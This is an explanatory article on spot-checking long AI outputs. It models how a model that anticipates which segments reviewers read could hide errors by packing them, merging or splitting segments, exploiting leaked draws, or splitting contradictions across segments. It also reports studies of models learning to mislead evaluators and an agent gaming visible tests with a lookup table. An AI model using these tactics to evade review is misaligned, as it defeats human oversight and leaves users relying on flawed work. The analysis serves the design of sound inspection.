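# Where a model puts its errors when it can predict which parts of its output will be checked

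## Checking part of a long output, and why the place of an error matters

Partial inspection means checking some parts of a long piece of work and trusting the rest. Auditors do this with ledgers, and customs officers do it with containers. People increasingly do it with the output of AI models, which can write a long report, a mathematical proof or a whole codebase faster than anyone can read it. The practice is statistically sound when an error is equally likely to fall anywhere, because the parts people read are then a fair sample of the rest. It becomes unreliable if errors collect in the unread parts, which can happen whenever a model can predict, even roughly, where its readers will look.

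### Why nobody reads all of it

Careful checking is slow. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people fact-checked a data-driven article with a purpose-built tool. They averaged 6.0 verdicts each in sessions averaging 24.3 minutes, or about four minutes per verdict. At that pace, a report with 40 checkable claims would take around two hours and forty minutes. This estimate is rough, since the participants picked the claims themselves and the tool offered automatic checks, but a reviewer with a dozen such reports will skip some claims.

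Skipping checks can also be sensible. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI reviewer checked AI-drafted briefs about companies. According to the reviewer's prompt, each lookup took 3 minutes and each missed error wasted 10 hours. Nine lookups covered every line of a brief, so a full check took 27 minutes. Since a missed error would waste 600 minutes, the full check was worthwhile only when the stated error rate was above 27/600, or 4.5%. That threshold depends on times the experimenters chose, so it shouldn't be applied to other settings. But in general, the fewer errors a model makes, the harder it is to justify reading everything it writes.

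In software development, the volume of code can grow faster than people's capacity to review it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to the codebase) grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the pool of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review made up for much of the decline. The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, though revert rates would not capture slower damage.

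Volume looks like a better explanation than reviewers trusting AI more than their colleagues, for which the evidence is weak. He and colleagues found that, after the mandate, AI-authored pull requests were about as likely to get a human review as comparable ones from the same developer in the same month. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), an analysis covering 224 organisations, did find lower human review rates for AI pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor.

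Much of the work that AI models do goes unreviewed. In the open-source projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) covers, 79.0% of the merged pull requests made jointly by a person and an AI had no outside review or comments. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) infer from AI companies' own voluntary reports that people review less than 0.01% of the activity of the companies' internal AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools).

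Those figures mostly count whole pieces of work that nobody opened, but people also leave parts of a single piece unread. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using Claude to translate Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another in 11 days, a change that added over a million lines. Sumner relied on an existing test suite and on separate instances of Claude that reviewed the code. He also read "a lot of the code" himself, but far from all of it. The team later fixed 19 known regressions.

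Proofs, too, are sometimes checked only in part. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten mathematical results with arguments produced by an internal model. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reviews 18 assessments of them. No confirmed substantive error in a main result remains in that record, but one assessment of the first result recomputed a central constant without rederiving every estimate behind it, and a reviewer of the eighth found some passages too compressed to verify completely. The principal results also have machine-checked versions, though people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the published one. Sienicki and Sienicki state that failing to find an error does not verify a whole proof.

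### Segments, rules and draws

A segment is a part of a long output that someone can inspect by itself, such as a section of a report, a single claim, a file of code or a step in a chain of reasoning. The inspection rule is the procedure, possibly random, for choosing which segments the inspector reads, such as "read the first eight" or "read eight at random".

Most inspection rules in practice are unwritten habits. Of the 30 peer reviewers who answered a survey in *GhostCite* (2026), 76.7% said they do not thoroughly check a paper's references. The sample is small, but the habit they describe leaves a very predictable gap in what gets checked. According to *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), developers use a coding agent's own summary of its changes to decide what to inspect, which gives the agent some influence over what they check.

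The draw is the set of segments that the rule selects for one output. A fixed habit gives the same draw every time, while a lottery gives a new one for each output.

An error is accidental if its position does not depend on where the checks fall. For example, a model might misread a source while writing segment 23, and would have misread it whether or not anyone was going to check that segment. An error is placed if its position depends on where checks are expected, either because the model chose the position deliberately or because training that rewarded passing the checks produced it.

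Detection odds are the probability that the inspector finds a given error. They are a product of two numbers:

detection odds = (chance that the inspector reads the segment) × (chance that the inspector then notices the error)

### Eight segments out of forty

Suppose a report has 40 segments and contains one error, and a reviewer has time to read 8 of the segments. For simplicity, suppose also that she always notices an error in a segment she reads, so the second number in the product is 1.

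Suppose the error is accidental and equally likely to be in any of the 40 segments. The reviewer has a 20% chance (8/40) of finding it whether she reads the first 8 segments or 8 chosen at random. In this case, choosing at random is wasted effort, and reading from the top takes less time because each segment follows on from the last and is easier to understand in order.

Now suppose a model has placed the error and knows the reviewer's habit. Against a reviewer who reads the first 8, it puts the error in segment 9 or later and the detection odds are 0%. Against a reviewer who draws at random, the same knowledge gains it nothing. There are about 77 million ways to choose 8 segments out of 40, and uniform random inspection makes every one of them equally likely. Each segment belongs to exactly a fifth of those sets, so wherever the error goes, the odds are still 20%. (No other way of spending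 the same 8 readings guarantees more, which the next section proves.)

The reviewer can't tell from her own checks whether a model's errors are accidental or placed where she won't look. Finding no errors in the first 8 segments is mildly reassuring about accidental errors in the other 32. It gives no reassurance if the model knows she reads only the first 8 and avoids putting errors there, because those segments would be clean whether the rest held no errors or twenty.

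Assuming a perfect reader is generous. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge whether AI-written programs were correct, before and after the model went through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method that trains a model on a reward designed to imitate human approval. People wrongly accepted 29.6% of incorrect programs before that training and 47.9% afterwards, so the chance of noticing fell from about 70% to about 52%. At those rates, the 20% for a random draw becomes 14% and then about 10%. This loss comes from errors that are harder to see even when someone is looking at them. Placement is a separate problem because it affects the chance that the inspector reads the segment at all.

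### What it takes to anticipate a check

To say that a model "anticipates" inspection can mean several things, and they have very different consequences.

The model may have access to the rule the reviewer uses to choose segments. If she always reads the first 8 segments, the rule is enough to predict which ones she will read. If she chooses 8 uniformly at random, the rule doesn't reveal which ones, so she could print "I will read 8 segments at random" at the top of the assignment without making the check less effective.

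The model may be able to determine which segments will be checked. That defeats every rule that leaves part of the output unread, including random selection. This could happen if someone selected the segments before the model wrote the report and left the list where the model could see it, or if the random numbers came from a source the model could reproduce. A coding agent that can run the tests while it works is in much the same position, since it can see exactly what those tests check.

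The model may also know neither the rule for choosing segments nor which ones were drawn, but have a guess that is better than chance. Suppose the reviewer favors openings and picks 4 segments at random from the first 10 and 4 from the remaining 30. Each early segment then has a 40% chance of being read, and each later one about 13%. An accidental error that is equally likely to fall in any segment still has a 20% chance of being read. But a model that merely suspects people read openings more closely, and puts its error later on, lowers that chance by a third, from 20% to about 13%.

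| Inspection rule | Accidental error, equally likely anywhere | Placed by a model that knows the rule | Placed by a model that knows the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first 8 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 from the first 10, 4 from the other 30 | 20% | about 13% | 0% |
| Any 8, uniformly at random | 20% | 20% | 0% |

### Two routes to a placed error

Training can concentrate errors in the parts of a report that graders don't read, even if nobody intends it and the model has no concept of a reviewer. Suppose a model starts out making five errors per 40-segment report, spread evenly, so that on average one falls in the first 8 segments, and the graders who score its reports during training read only those 8. A flaw in segment 3 lowers the report's score, so training makes such flaws rarer, but it puts no pressure on a flaw in segment 30, which doesn't affect the score. In the simplest case, the model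 ends up making no errors in the first 8 segments and still makes about four per report in segments 9 to 40.

Wen and colleagues produced a similar result with program tests instead of segments. Their pilot study showed that evaluators typically judge a program by writing a couple of simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. Before this training, the model's incorrect programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After it, the model produced incorrect programs that passed all of the three to five tests evaluators wrote on the spot, which it had never seen, so the remaining faults had to lie in inputs the evaluators had not tried.

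In the other route, a model deliberately reasons about what the inspector will check and chooses accordingly. The nearest example comes from *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), which gave coding agents large programming tasks with visible tests they could run while working, then scored the results on held-out tests they never saw. One agent, asked to write a C compiler, ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line lookup table. Its "compiler" looked up answers in that table, and it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

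Exploits like this were rare. Far more often, Zhao and colleagues found agents writing features that each passed their own test but failed in combination, which they attributed to optimising for the individual checks. The lookup table is also a less clear case of deliberate choice than it seems. The label "deliberate" rests on an inspection of the finished program, which is strong evidence of what the agent built but weaker evidence of how it reasoned. And an automated search had picked the table over a genuine 7,900-line compiler from the same run because the table scored better on the visible tests, so the result partly reflects selection for passing the checks.

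The odds of detecting an error in a given segment don't depend on how it got there. The formula includes only the chance that someone reads the segment and the chance that they notice the error. Someone who reads only the first 8 segments will miss an error in segment 30 whether a model hid it there or training failed to remove it.

The routes lead to different results when the reviewer changes which segments she checks. Say she switches from the first 8 segments to the last 8. Errors left over from training are still spread across segments 9 to 40, so she now catches each of them with probability 8/32, or 25%, at least until someone trains the model against the new habit. A model that chooses where to put its errors, and learns of the switch, moves them at once, and her chance of catching them returns to zero. So a surprise change can expose trained-in errors but does little against a model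 that keeps track of its reviewers. Fixing the training itself, for example by having graders read segments from all over the report, addresses the cause when the placement is unintended. It offers much less protection against a model that has found out which segments will be drawn, where the remedy is to keep the draw secret until the output is final.

Tools for catching bad outputs may not transfer between the routes either. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared. The method had scored 99.3% on that model, where 50% is chance. On their own model, which had learned to mislead evaluators without anyone intending it, the probe did little better than chance. This is one detection method tested on small models from 2024, and a trigger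 installed by researchers is only a stand-in for a model that reasons about its inspectors. The result is therefore a reason for caution about applying remedies from one route to the other, but it doesn't prove that none will work.

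## Detection odds when inspection is random and the error is placed on purpose

If a reviewer reads 8 of 40 segments chosen uniformly at random, she has a 20% chance of reading the segment that contains a placed error. No other rule for choosing 8 segments can guarantee a higher chance, because the average chance of inspection across the segments is always 20%. This figure applies to a single error contained in one segment. A model placing several errors can still improve its chances of avoiding detection under random inspection, mostly by choosing where the errors are relative to each other.

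### Why no rule beats k/n

Any rule that selects k of n segments gives each segment i a probability pᵢ of being selected. For example, if the rule selects 4 of the first 10 segments and 4 of the other 30 at random, pᵢ is 4/10 for each of the first 10 and 4/30 for each of the rest.

1. The pᵢ add up to k, because their sum is the average number of segments in a draw and every draw contains exactly k. (In the example, 10 × 4/10 + 30 × 4/30 = 8.)
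2. There are n of these probabilities, so their average is k/n.
3. The smallest of them can't be larger than the average, so at least one segment has a pᵢ of k/n or less.
4. A model that knows the rule can work out every pᵢ and put its error where pᵢ is smallest. The reviewer then reads the error with probability at most k/n.

Uniform random inspection reaches this limit. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k segments out of n. A given segment appears in C(n−1, k−1) of those sets, since the other k−1 members come from the remaining n−1 segments, so its chance of being inspected is C(n−1, k−1)/C(n, k) = k/n.

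Election audits can also select precincts by a public rule. Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Auditing Elections When Precincts Have Different Sizes*, assume that someone rigging an election knows each precinct's chance of a recount, since the law may prescribe the method, but doesn't know which precincts the dice will select. They suggest publishing the table of probabilities and a video of the dice rolls. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which applies spot checks to AI computations, likewise assumes that the adversary acts before learning which blocks the client will verify, or how many.

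Reading k of n segments at random gives a k/n chance of finding a single error, if the reader notices every error she reads. A 95% chance therefore requires reading 38 of 40 segments, which is nearly all of them. If she notices only 70% of the errors she reads, reading all 40 segments once gives a 70% chance. She could read some segments twice to notice more, but if she has time for only a few readings, she is more likely to catch the error by reading different segments. With eight readings, she has a 14% chance if she reads eight segments once and about a 9% chance (10% × 91%) if she reads four segments twice, even if the second reading has a 70% chance of catching an error the first missed.

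### The same problem as a game of hide-and-seek

So far the model has known the reviewer's rule. Suppose instead that it knows nothing about her and puts its error in one of the 40 segments uniformly at random. Whichever 8 segments she reads, she finds the error with probability 8/40, or 20%. The model can therefore keep the detection probability from rising above 20% without knowing her plan. She can likewise keep it from falling below 20% without knowing the model's plan, by choosing her 8 segments uniformly at random. Game theorists call this 20% the minimax value of the game.

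*Hide-and-Seek Game with Capacitated Locations and Imperfect Detection* (Bahamondes and Dahan, 2023) traces hide-and-seek games to von Neumann, who in 1953 described a game in which a hider chooses a cell in a square grid and a seeker chooses a row or a column. The version closest to partial inspection comes from biology. In *Succession of hide–seek and pursuit–evasion at heterogeneous locations*, Gal and Casas model a predator that searches k places for one hidden prey, which may escape even after the predator finds it. An escape corresponds to a reviewer reading an error without noticing it.

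*A Normal Form Game Model of Search and Pursuit* (Alpern and Lee, 2018) restates the solution. Let qᵢ be the chance that the searcher succeeds after looking in place i. The value of the game is either k divided by the sum of all the 1/qᵢ or the smallest qᵢ, whichever is smaller. (The printed formula leaves out a reciprocal that is needed for the hiding probabilities to add up to 1.) When every qᵢ equals q, the value is kq/n, which again gives 14% when a reader checks 8 of 40 segments and notices 70% of the errors in them.

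The formula also shows when uniform random inspection stops being the best rule. Suppose the reader notices 70% of errors in 30 of the segments but only 35% in the other 10, which might be dense tables. If she draws uniformly, the model puts its error in a table and she catches it 7% of the time (20% × 35%). Her best rule reads each table with probability 32% and each of the other segments with probability 16%. This still averages 8 segments, and it catches the error 11.2% of the time wherever the model puts it. So she should look more often where errors are harder to see, which is the opposite of what a tired reader would do. (How much an error matters can also differ between segments, and that changes the best rule again.)

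The result also holds when the violator's losses don't equal the inspector's gains. *Inspection Games with Local and Global Allocation Bounds* (Deutsch, Golany and colleagues, 2013) covers this case and also lets the violator choose to comply. If all sites are alike and the inspection budget is too small to deter the violation altogether, the solution again reduces to that budget divided by the number of sites.

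### Several errors, spread out or packed together

Now suppose the report contains five errors in five different segments. The first segment the reviewer draws misses all of them with probability 35/40. Given that, the second misses with probability 34/39, the third with 33/38, and so on through the eighth. The product of the eight fractions is about 31%, so she reads at least one of the errors with probability 69%. For b flawed segments in general:

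chance of reading at least one = 1 − C(n−b, k) / C(n, k)

Again, no rule for choosing 8 segments can guarantee more than a 69% chance of including an error. If the model scatters its five errors at random, any set of 8 segments includes at least one with probability 69%. Every rule therefore averages 69% over all possible arrangements of the errors, so no rule can exceed 69% on all of them.

With several errors, the chance of detection depends on which segments the rule selects together, as well as on each segment's own chance of selection. Suppose the reviewer divides the report into five blocks of 8 consecutive segments and reads one block at random. Each segment still has a 20% chance of being read, so a single error is as likely to be caught as before. But a model that knows about the blocks can put all five errors in the same one, which lowers the chance of catching at least one from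 69% to 20%. Uniform random inspection therefore has to make every set of 8 segments equally likely, not just every individual segment.

A seemingly equivalent method is to give each segment a separate 20% chance of being read. She then has a 67% chance of reading at least one of the five errors, slightly less than 69%, because the number of segments she reads now varies. The difference can be larger, as in an example from *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) with 100 items, 50 of them bad, and a 1% selection rate. Drawing exactly one item finds a bad one half the time, while giving each item its own 1% chance finds one only 39.5% of the time because it often selects nothing.

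Random checks are good at finding widespread problems but much worse at finding rare ones. In *SciCheck* (2026), a verifier re-runs randomly chosen segments of an AI training run to see whether the computation was carried out. If 10% of the segments are fabricated, 29 checks give a 95% chance of drawing at least one of them, however long the run is. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) considers an attacker who alters 100 of the roughly 27 million blocks of weights in a compressed language model. A 95% chance of finding at least one altered block then takes at least 260,000 checks and at most about 810,000. The number rises as fewer blocks are altered, and with only one altered block the verifier has to check nearly all of them. In a report of 40 segments, a 95% chance of reading at least one flawed segment takes 18 readings if five are flawed, 31 if two are, and 38 if only one is.

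This gives the model a reason to group its errors. If all five are in one segment, the reviewer has a 20% chance of checking that segment. The chance that she finds no errors rises from 31% to 80%, even though the segments are still drawn at random and the report contains just as many errors.

The gap is smaller, but remains, when the reader misses some errors. If she notices each error with probability 70%, independently of the others, she catches at least one of the five spread-out errors about 54% of the time. Her chance of catching at least one of the five packed errors stays at about 20%, because if she opens their segment, she is almost certain not to miss all five.

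The model's benefit from packing errors together depends on what the reviewer does after finding one. The table assumes that the reviewer notices every error in the segments she reads.

| Where the five errors are | She finds at least one | Average number she finds | She finds all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five segments, one in each | 69% | 1 | under 0.01% |
| Three segments, holding two, two and one | 50% | 1 | 0.6% |
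| One segment | 20% | 1 | 20% |

The average is the same in every row because each error has a 20% chance of being detected wherever it lies. Bahamondes and Dahan study a game in which the hider tries to maximize the average number of undetected items and the seeker tries to minimize it, and they show that the solution depends only on how often the seeker inspects each location and how many items the hider puts there on average. For a reviewer who corrects the errors she finds and passes the rest, packing makes no difference on average.

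The first column matters if one error is enough to make her reject the report or read all of it. Nuclear inspection works on that basis. According to *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines detection probability as the chance of finding at least one defective item when enough items are defective to account for a significant quantity of nuclear material. In *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans*, the adversary packs by taking all the material from as few items as possible.

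The last column matters to someone who needs the finished report to be free of errors. For that person, spreading errors out is worse than packing them together, though both are bad. Escalation seems the better policy in most cases because finding one error leads to a full reading, but it also gives the model a reason to pack its errors together.

There is usually a limit to how many errors can be packed into one segment, because five wrong figures in one paragraph may look odd even to a reader who checks none of them. Bahamondes and Dahan give each location a maximum capacity, and election auditors similarly assume that a cheat wouldn't risk switching more than about 20% of the votes in a precinct. If a segment can hold only two errors before it looks wrong, five errors need three segments, and the odds of finding at least one go back up to 50%. But a limit like this doesn't raise the odds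 of catching a single serious error, which stays in one segment unless the format spreads it across several, as error-correcting codes do with stored data.

### Errors that no single segment contains

Segment 6 defines a "customer" as anyone who has ever opened an account. Segment 31 reports revenue per customer using only active accounts. Each segment is fine by itself, so a reader can notice the contradiction only by reading both.

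The chance of drawing both is (8/40) × (7/39) = 56/1560, or about 3.6%. A draw of 8 segments contains 28 of the report's 780 pairs, so the averaging argument applies again, and no rule can give every pair a chance above 28/780, the same 3.6%. If the fault only shows when three particular segments are read together, the chance of drawing all three is about 0.6%. For a better than even chance of drawing a given pair, the sample must include 29 segments, nearly three quarters of the report.

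Faults like this can be ordinary. Zhao and colleagues saw features that failed only in combination, and a reviewer who opens the file for one such feature can find nothing wrong with it. The model doesn't need to guess where she'll look, because it can put the two halves of the fault anywhere, provided they are in different segments.

A reviewer who knows which segments depend on each other can improve her odds of catching contradictions by drawing those segments together. Suppose the 40 segments form 20 linked pairs, such as a method and its results, and she draws 4 pairs at random. She still reads 8 segments, and each still has a 20% chance of being read, but the chance that she reads both sides of a contradiction within a pair rises from 3.6% to 20%. However, she is less likely to find separate errors that share a pair. If both segments in a pair contain an error, she has a 20% chance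 of reading at least one of them, compared with 36% under a uniform draw. She will also miss contradictions between segments she didn't link unless she happens to draw both pairs. Drawing by pairs is probably worth using where the dependencies are obvious, as between a definition and the calculation that uses it.

### Unequal segments, and who draws the boundaries

A long segment has room for more errors than a short one. Aslam and colleagues show how much this can matter with 2004 data from an Ohio congressional district, whose 640 precincts ranged from 132 to 1,637 votes. They assume a winning margin of 1% and a cheat who switches at most 20% of the votes in any precinct. If all precincts were the same size, the cheat would need to corrupt 16 of them, and recounting 93 at random would catch at least one with probability 92%. With the real sizes, corrupting the 7 largest precincts is enough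 to change the result. Recounting 93 at random then catches at least one with a probability of only 67%, and uniform sampling needs 193 recounts to reach 92% again.

Aslam and colleagues address this by giving larger precincts a higher chance of being recounted. In one version, the largest precinct has a 41% chance of selection and the smallest 4%, and recounting about 93 precincts on average brings the chance of detection back to 92%. A cheat then has less reason to target large precincts and more reason to corrupt many small ones, which a random sample is good at catching.

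Weighting the draw by size is risky for reports, though. An election thief has to move a certain number of votes, and small precincts don't have enough of them, but a false claim can fit into the shortest segment of a report. If the reviewer weights her draw by length, a model with one error to hide will put it in a short segment, where the odds of its being checked are well below k/n. Weighting by length makes sense when she is worried about a large amount of bad material. If a single bad sentence would do the damage, it makes more sense to give every segment the same chance.

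Segments can also differ in how long they take to read. Suppose 30 segments take 10 minutes each, 10 take 30 minutes each, and the reviewer has two hours. Under a solution that Alpern and Lee give for two types of location, she reads 6 short segments and 2 long ones, chosen at random within each type. Each segment then has a 20% chance of being read, which equals her share of the total reading time (120 minutes out of 600). Unequal lengths therefore needn't lower her chance of catching a single error. But if she skipped the long segments, she would miss any error placed in one. She would also miss an error in any segment that takes more than two hours to read in full, because she could never include it in her draw. Similarly, the hider in Alpern and Lee's model always wins by choosing a place that takes longer to search than the searcher has.

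Random inspection is harder to manage when the model sets the segment boundaries, as it does whenever the segments are its own sections or files. The model can then concentrate errors in fewer segments without moving any text. Suppose the five flawed segments that had a 69% chance of detection are next to each other. If the model puts them under a single heading, the report has 36 segments, only one of them flawed, and a draw of 8 finds it with probability 22%. The model can also split harmless material into more segments. If a reviewer always reads 8 segments, splitting the report into 80 halves the chance of finding a single error to 10%. Reading a fixed share of the segments prevents the gain from splitting but not from merging.

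The reviewer can divide the report into pieces of similar length after the model has finished it. The model then gains nothing from where it places headings, but a cut can still fall in an awkward place. In an example from SciCheck involving training runs, one check drew a partly fabricated segment in which the first 35 of 50 steps were genuine. Its error was 0.58, on a scale where a fully fabricated segment scores 1, and the threshold for failing was 0.65, so the segment passed. A boundary can also separate a claim from the evidence against it, so that the reviewer has to read both segments to see the error. Reading a little way past each boundary helps with this when the claim and the evidence are close together.

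### How the odds build up over many outputs

A model that puts one error in every report is likely to be caught over a long enough series, even if the chance of detection is only 20% per report. If the reviewer makes a fresh, independent draw for each report, all ten errors in a series of ten escape with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so she catches at least one with probability 89%. If she notices only 70% of the errors she reads, that probability falls to 78%. For m reports with detection probability d in each, the probability of catching at least one error is 1 − (1 − d)ᵐ. With perfect reading, it passes 95% at the fourteenth report.

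This is probably the best argument for light random checks, but it depends on her drawing segments independently for each report. Suppose she picks 8 segment numbers once, keeps them secret and uses them for all ten reports. A model that always puts its error in segment 23 then has a single 20% chance of being caught, because 23 is on her list for every report or for none. If the model gets the list after the first report, it can put its errors in other segments in the remaining nine.

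Accumulation also does little to protect any single report. Each error still goes undiscovered 80% of the time, and on average four flawed reports pass before she catches one. That may be tolerable if she can go back and correct the earlier reports, but a later catch doesn't help if someone has already acted on one of them, for instance by installing its code on a live system.

Combining checks across reports works only against errors that recur. Ten clean checks are fair evidence that the model isn't placing an error in every report, because they would occur only 11% of the time if it were. If just one of the ten reports contains a placed error, all ten checks come back clean 80% of the time.

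## How partial knowledge of the inspected segments lowers the odds

To hide an error, a model only needs to find one segment that the reviewer probably won't read, and even an unreliable hint about which segments will be inspected can help. How much a hint lowers the odds of detection depends on the kind of hint and on the inspection rule. When every segment has a 20% chance of inspection, learning a single inspected position lowers the odds to zero under some rules, but only to about 18% under uniform random inspection.

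### What a hint is worth

Let the signal s be whatever the model observes about the draw before it decides where to put its error. Given s, each segment has an updated chance that the reviewer will read it, and the model picks the segment where that chance is lowest. If she notices every error she reads, the detection odds are the average of those lowest chances over all the signals the model might see:

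detection odds = Σₛ P(s) × minᵢ P(she reads segment i, given s)

Suppose the reviewer tosses a coin and then draws all 8 segments from either the first 20 or the last 20. Each segment still has a 20% chance of being read (half of 8/20), so a model that knows only this rule does no better than under a uniform draw. Now suppose the model guesses which half she chose and is right 75% of the time. When it guesses the first half, a segment there has a 30% chance of being read (75% × 40%), and a segment in the second half has a 10% chance (25% × 40%). If the model always puts its error in the half it thinks she didn't choose, the chance of detection falls from 20% to 10%. If its guesses were always right, that chance would fall to zero.

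A signal can't raise the odds of catching an error if the model knows how reliable the signal is, because the model could always ignore it. For the segment that the reviewer is least likely to read without a signal, the chance of being read stays the same when averaged over the possible signals. Under each signal, the model can choose a segment that is no more likely to be read than that one, so the average of the minimum chances can't exceed the original minimum.

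The same construction appears in quantitative information flow, which measures how much an observer can learn about a secret from a system's visible output. *An Algebraic Approach for Reasoning About Information Flow* (2018) defines an adversary's success after an observation as the expected value of his best choice given what he has seen. If he gains 1 when the reviewer misses the segment with the error and 0 when she reads it, his success is one minus the detection odds. *Quantifying vulnerability of secret generation using hyper-distributions (extended version)* (2017) shows more generally that when success is averaged over observations in this way and the measure is convex, as it is here, observing never lowers the adversary's expected success.

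The guarantee fails if the model relies on a bad hint. If its guess about which half will be inspected is right only 40% of the time and it acts on that guess, the reviewer catches the error 24% of the time (60% × 40%), more often than with no hint. But a model that could detect that its guesses were usually wrong could do the opposite of what they suggest and lower the chance of being caught to 16%.

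### Knowing where she reads and knowing where she doesn't

Reviewers often read certain segments every time and a random sample of the rest. Suppose a reviewer of a 40-segment output always reads the first 4 segments and draws another 4 at random from the remaining 36. If the model can predict the fixed segments and puts an error in one of the others, the reviewer has a 4/36, or about 11%, chance of catching it. Reading the fixed segments only reduces the number of places the model can hide the error from 40 to 36.

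The odds are the same if the reviewer draws all 8 segments uniformly and the model finds out 4 of them. In general, if the model learns j of the k positions in a uniform draw, and how it learns them reveals nothing else, the odds are (k − j)/(n − j). With one of the 8 positions known, the odds are 7/39, or 18%, and with six known they are about 6%.

Learning that the reviewer will *not* read a particular segment is much worse, because the model needs only one unread segment. Suppose it can find out whether she will read segment 1. Under a uniform draw, she skips that segment 80% of the time, and the model puts its error there. The other 20% of the time, it has to choose another segment, which she reads with probability 7/39. The chance of detection is therefore 8/40 × 7/39, or 3.6%.

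The answer about segment 1 carries about 0.7 bits of information on average, while the position of one randomly chosen inspected segment carries about 2.3. Yet the answer lowers the odds to 3.6%, and the position lowers them only to 18%. The amount of information a model has about the draw is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it can do, because the harm depends on whether the information identifies a segment that the reviewer won't read.

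Alon, Emek and colleagues prove a general version of this result in *Adversarial Leakage in Games*. They consider games in which a defender either succeeds or fails, and an adversary learns the answers to one or more yes/no questions about the defender's random choice. If the defender can guarantee success with probability q when nothing leaks, one well-chosen question lowers that probability to q² or less, and each further question squares the bound again. For the 40-segment report, q is 20%, so the bound after one question is 4%.

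Suppose the model can ask one question about whether a segment will be read. Under any rule, the reviewer reads some segment with probability at most q, and the model asks about that one. If the answer is no, the model puts its error there. If the answer is yes, then among the draws that include that segment, there is again some segment she reads with probability at most q, because no way of choosing draws can guarantee every segment a higher probability. The model puts its error in this second segment. The error is caught only if she reads both segments, which has probability at most q × q.

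Two leaked yes/no answers can direct the model to one of four segments, so it can find an unread one unless the reviewer reads all four. Under a uniform draw, that happens less than 0.1% of the time. Four answers are always enough because they can identify any one of the 16 segments, and the reviewer reads only 8.

These are worst cases, in which the adversary knows the rule and chooses the question. In what Alon and colleagues call the weak model, the adversary must fix its questions first, and the defender can then adapt. A reviewer can do this only if she knows what will leak. If she knew it would be information about segment 1, she could always read that segment and draw the other 7 from the remaining 39. The leak would then be useless, and the odds would stay at 18% instead of falling to 3.6%.

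### Equal chances are not enough

Reading every fifth segment from a random starting point is a common way to sample a long list because it is easy and spreads the readings evenly. The reviewer picks a number from 1 to 5, say 3, and reads segments 3, 8, 13 and so on up to 38. Each segment has a 20% chance of being read, as under a uniform draw. But there are only five possible draws, so a model that learns one inspected position can infer all eight. If it puts its errors in other segments, the odds of detection are zero.

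If the report is divided into eight blocks of five segments and one segment is drawn from each block, a model that knows one inspected position can again reduce the odds of being caught to zero. There are 390,625 possible draws, and the known position gives no information about the other seven blocks, but it does show that the other four segments in its own block won't be inspected. The model needs only one of those four to place an error.

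Even without a leak, the model can also exploit the every-fifth rule by putting all its errors in the same possible draw. Reading a single block of 8 consecutive segments has the same weakness. Two errors five segments apart, such as in segments 3 and 8, have a 20% risk of detection, the same as one error, whereas a uniform draw would include at least one of them 36% of the time. Even eight errors, in every fifth segment from 3 to 38, have only a 20% risk, compared with 86% under a uniform draw.

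Drawing one segment per block avoids this second weakness. The model does best to put two errors in different blocks, and the reviewer then finds at least one of them 36% of the time. With five errors, she finds at least one 67% of the time, close to the 69% for a uniform draw. Block sampling is therefore a reasonable choice when nothing can leak and the reviewer wants her readings spread through the report.

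The table compares these rules with a uniform draw and with giving each segment an independent 20% chance of being inspected. The middle three columns are for a single error.

| Inspection rule | No leak | Model learns one inspected position | Model learns whether she reads one segment of its choice | At least one of two errors, no leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every fifth segment, random start | 20% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
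| One segment from each block of five | 20% | 0% | 0% | 36% |
| Any 8, uniformly at random | 20% | 18% | 3.6% | 36% |
| A separate 20% chance for each segment | 20% | 20% | 4% | 36% |

When the model can ask about one segment of its choice, the reviewer catches the error only if she reads both that segment and the one the model then chooses for the error. The odds therefore equal the smallest chance, over all pairs of segments, that she reads both. Under the every-fifth rule, she never reads segments 1 and 2 together, so the odds are zero. By the same averaging argument used for contradictions between two segments, no rule for choosing 8 segments can give every pair more than a 3.6% chance of being read together, so the uniform draw is the best available rule against this leak too.

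Deciding separately whether to read each segment works slightly better than drawing exactly 8 at random, because learning that segment 12 will be read doesn't change the odds for the others. With a fixed total of 8, it would make every other segment slightly less likely to be read. The drawback of separate chances is that she will quite often read 5 or 11 segments instead of 8.

### Leaks in security games

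Researchers who schedule guards and patrols have studied the same problem using security games, in which a defender with limited resources protects some of a set of targets and an attacker chooses which one to attack. *Game Theory for Security*, by Tambe, Jain and colleagues, describes the standard version, which underlies systems for placing checkpoints at Los Angeles International Airport and air marshals on flights. In this version, the attacker knows the defender's probabilities but not the day's assignment. Under that assumption, only each target's own chance of protection affects the result, not which targets the defender protects together.

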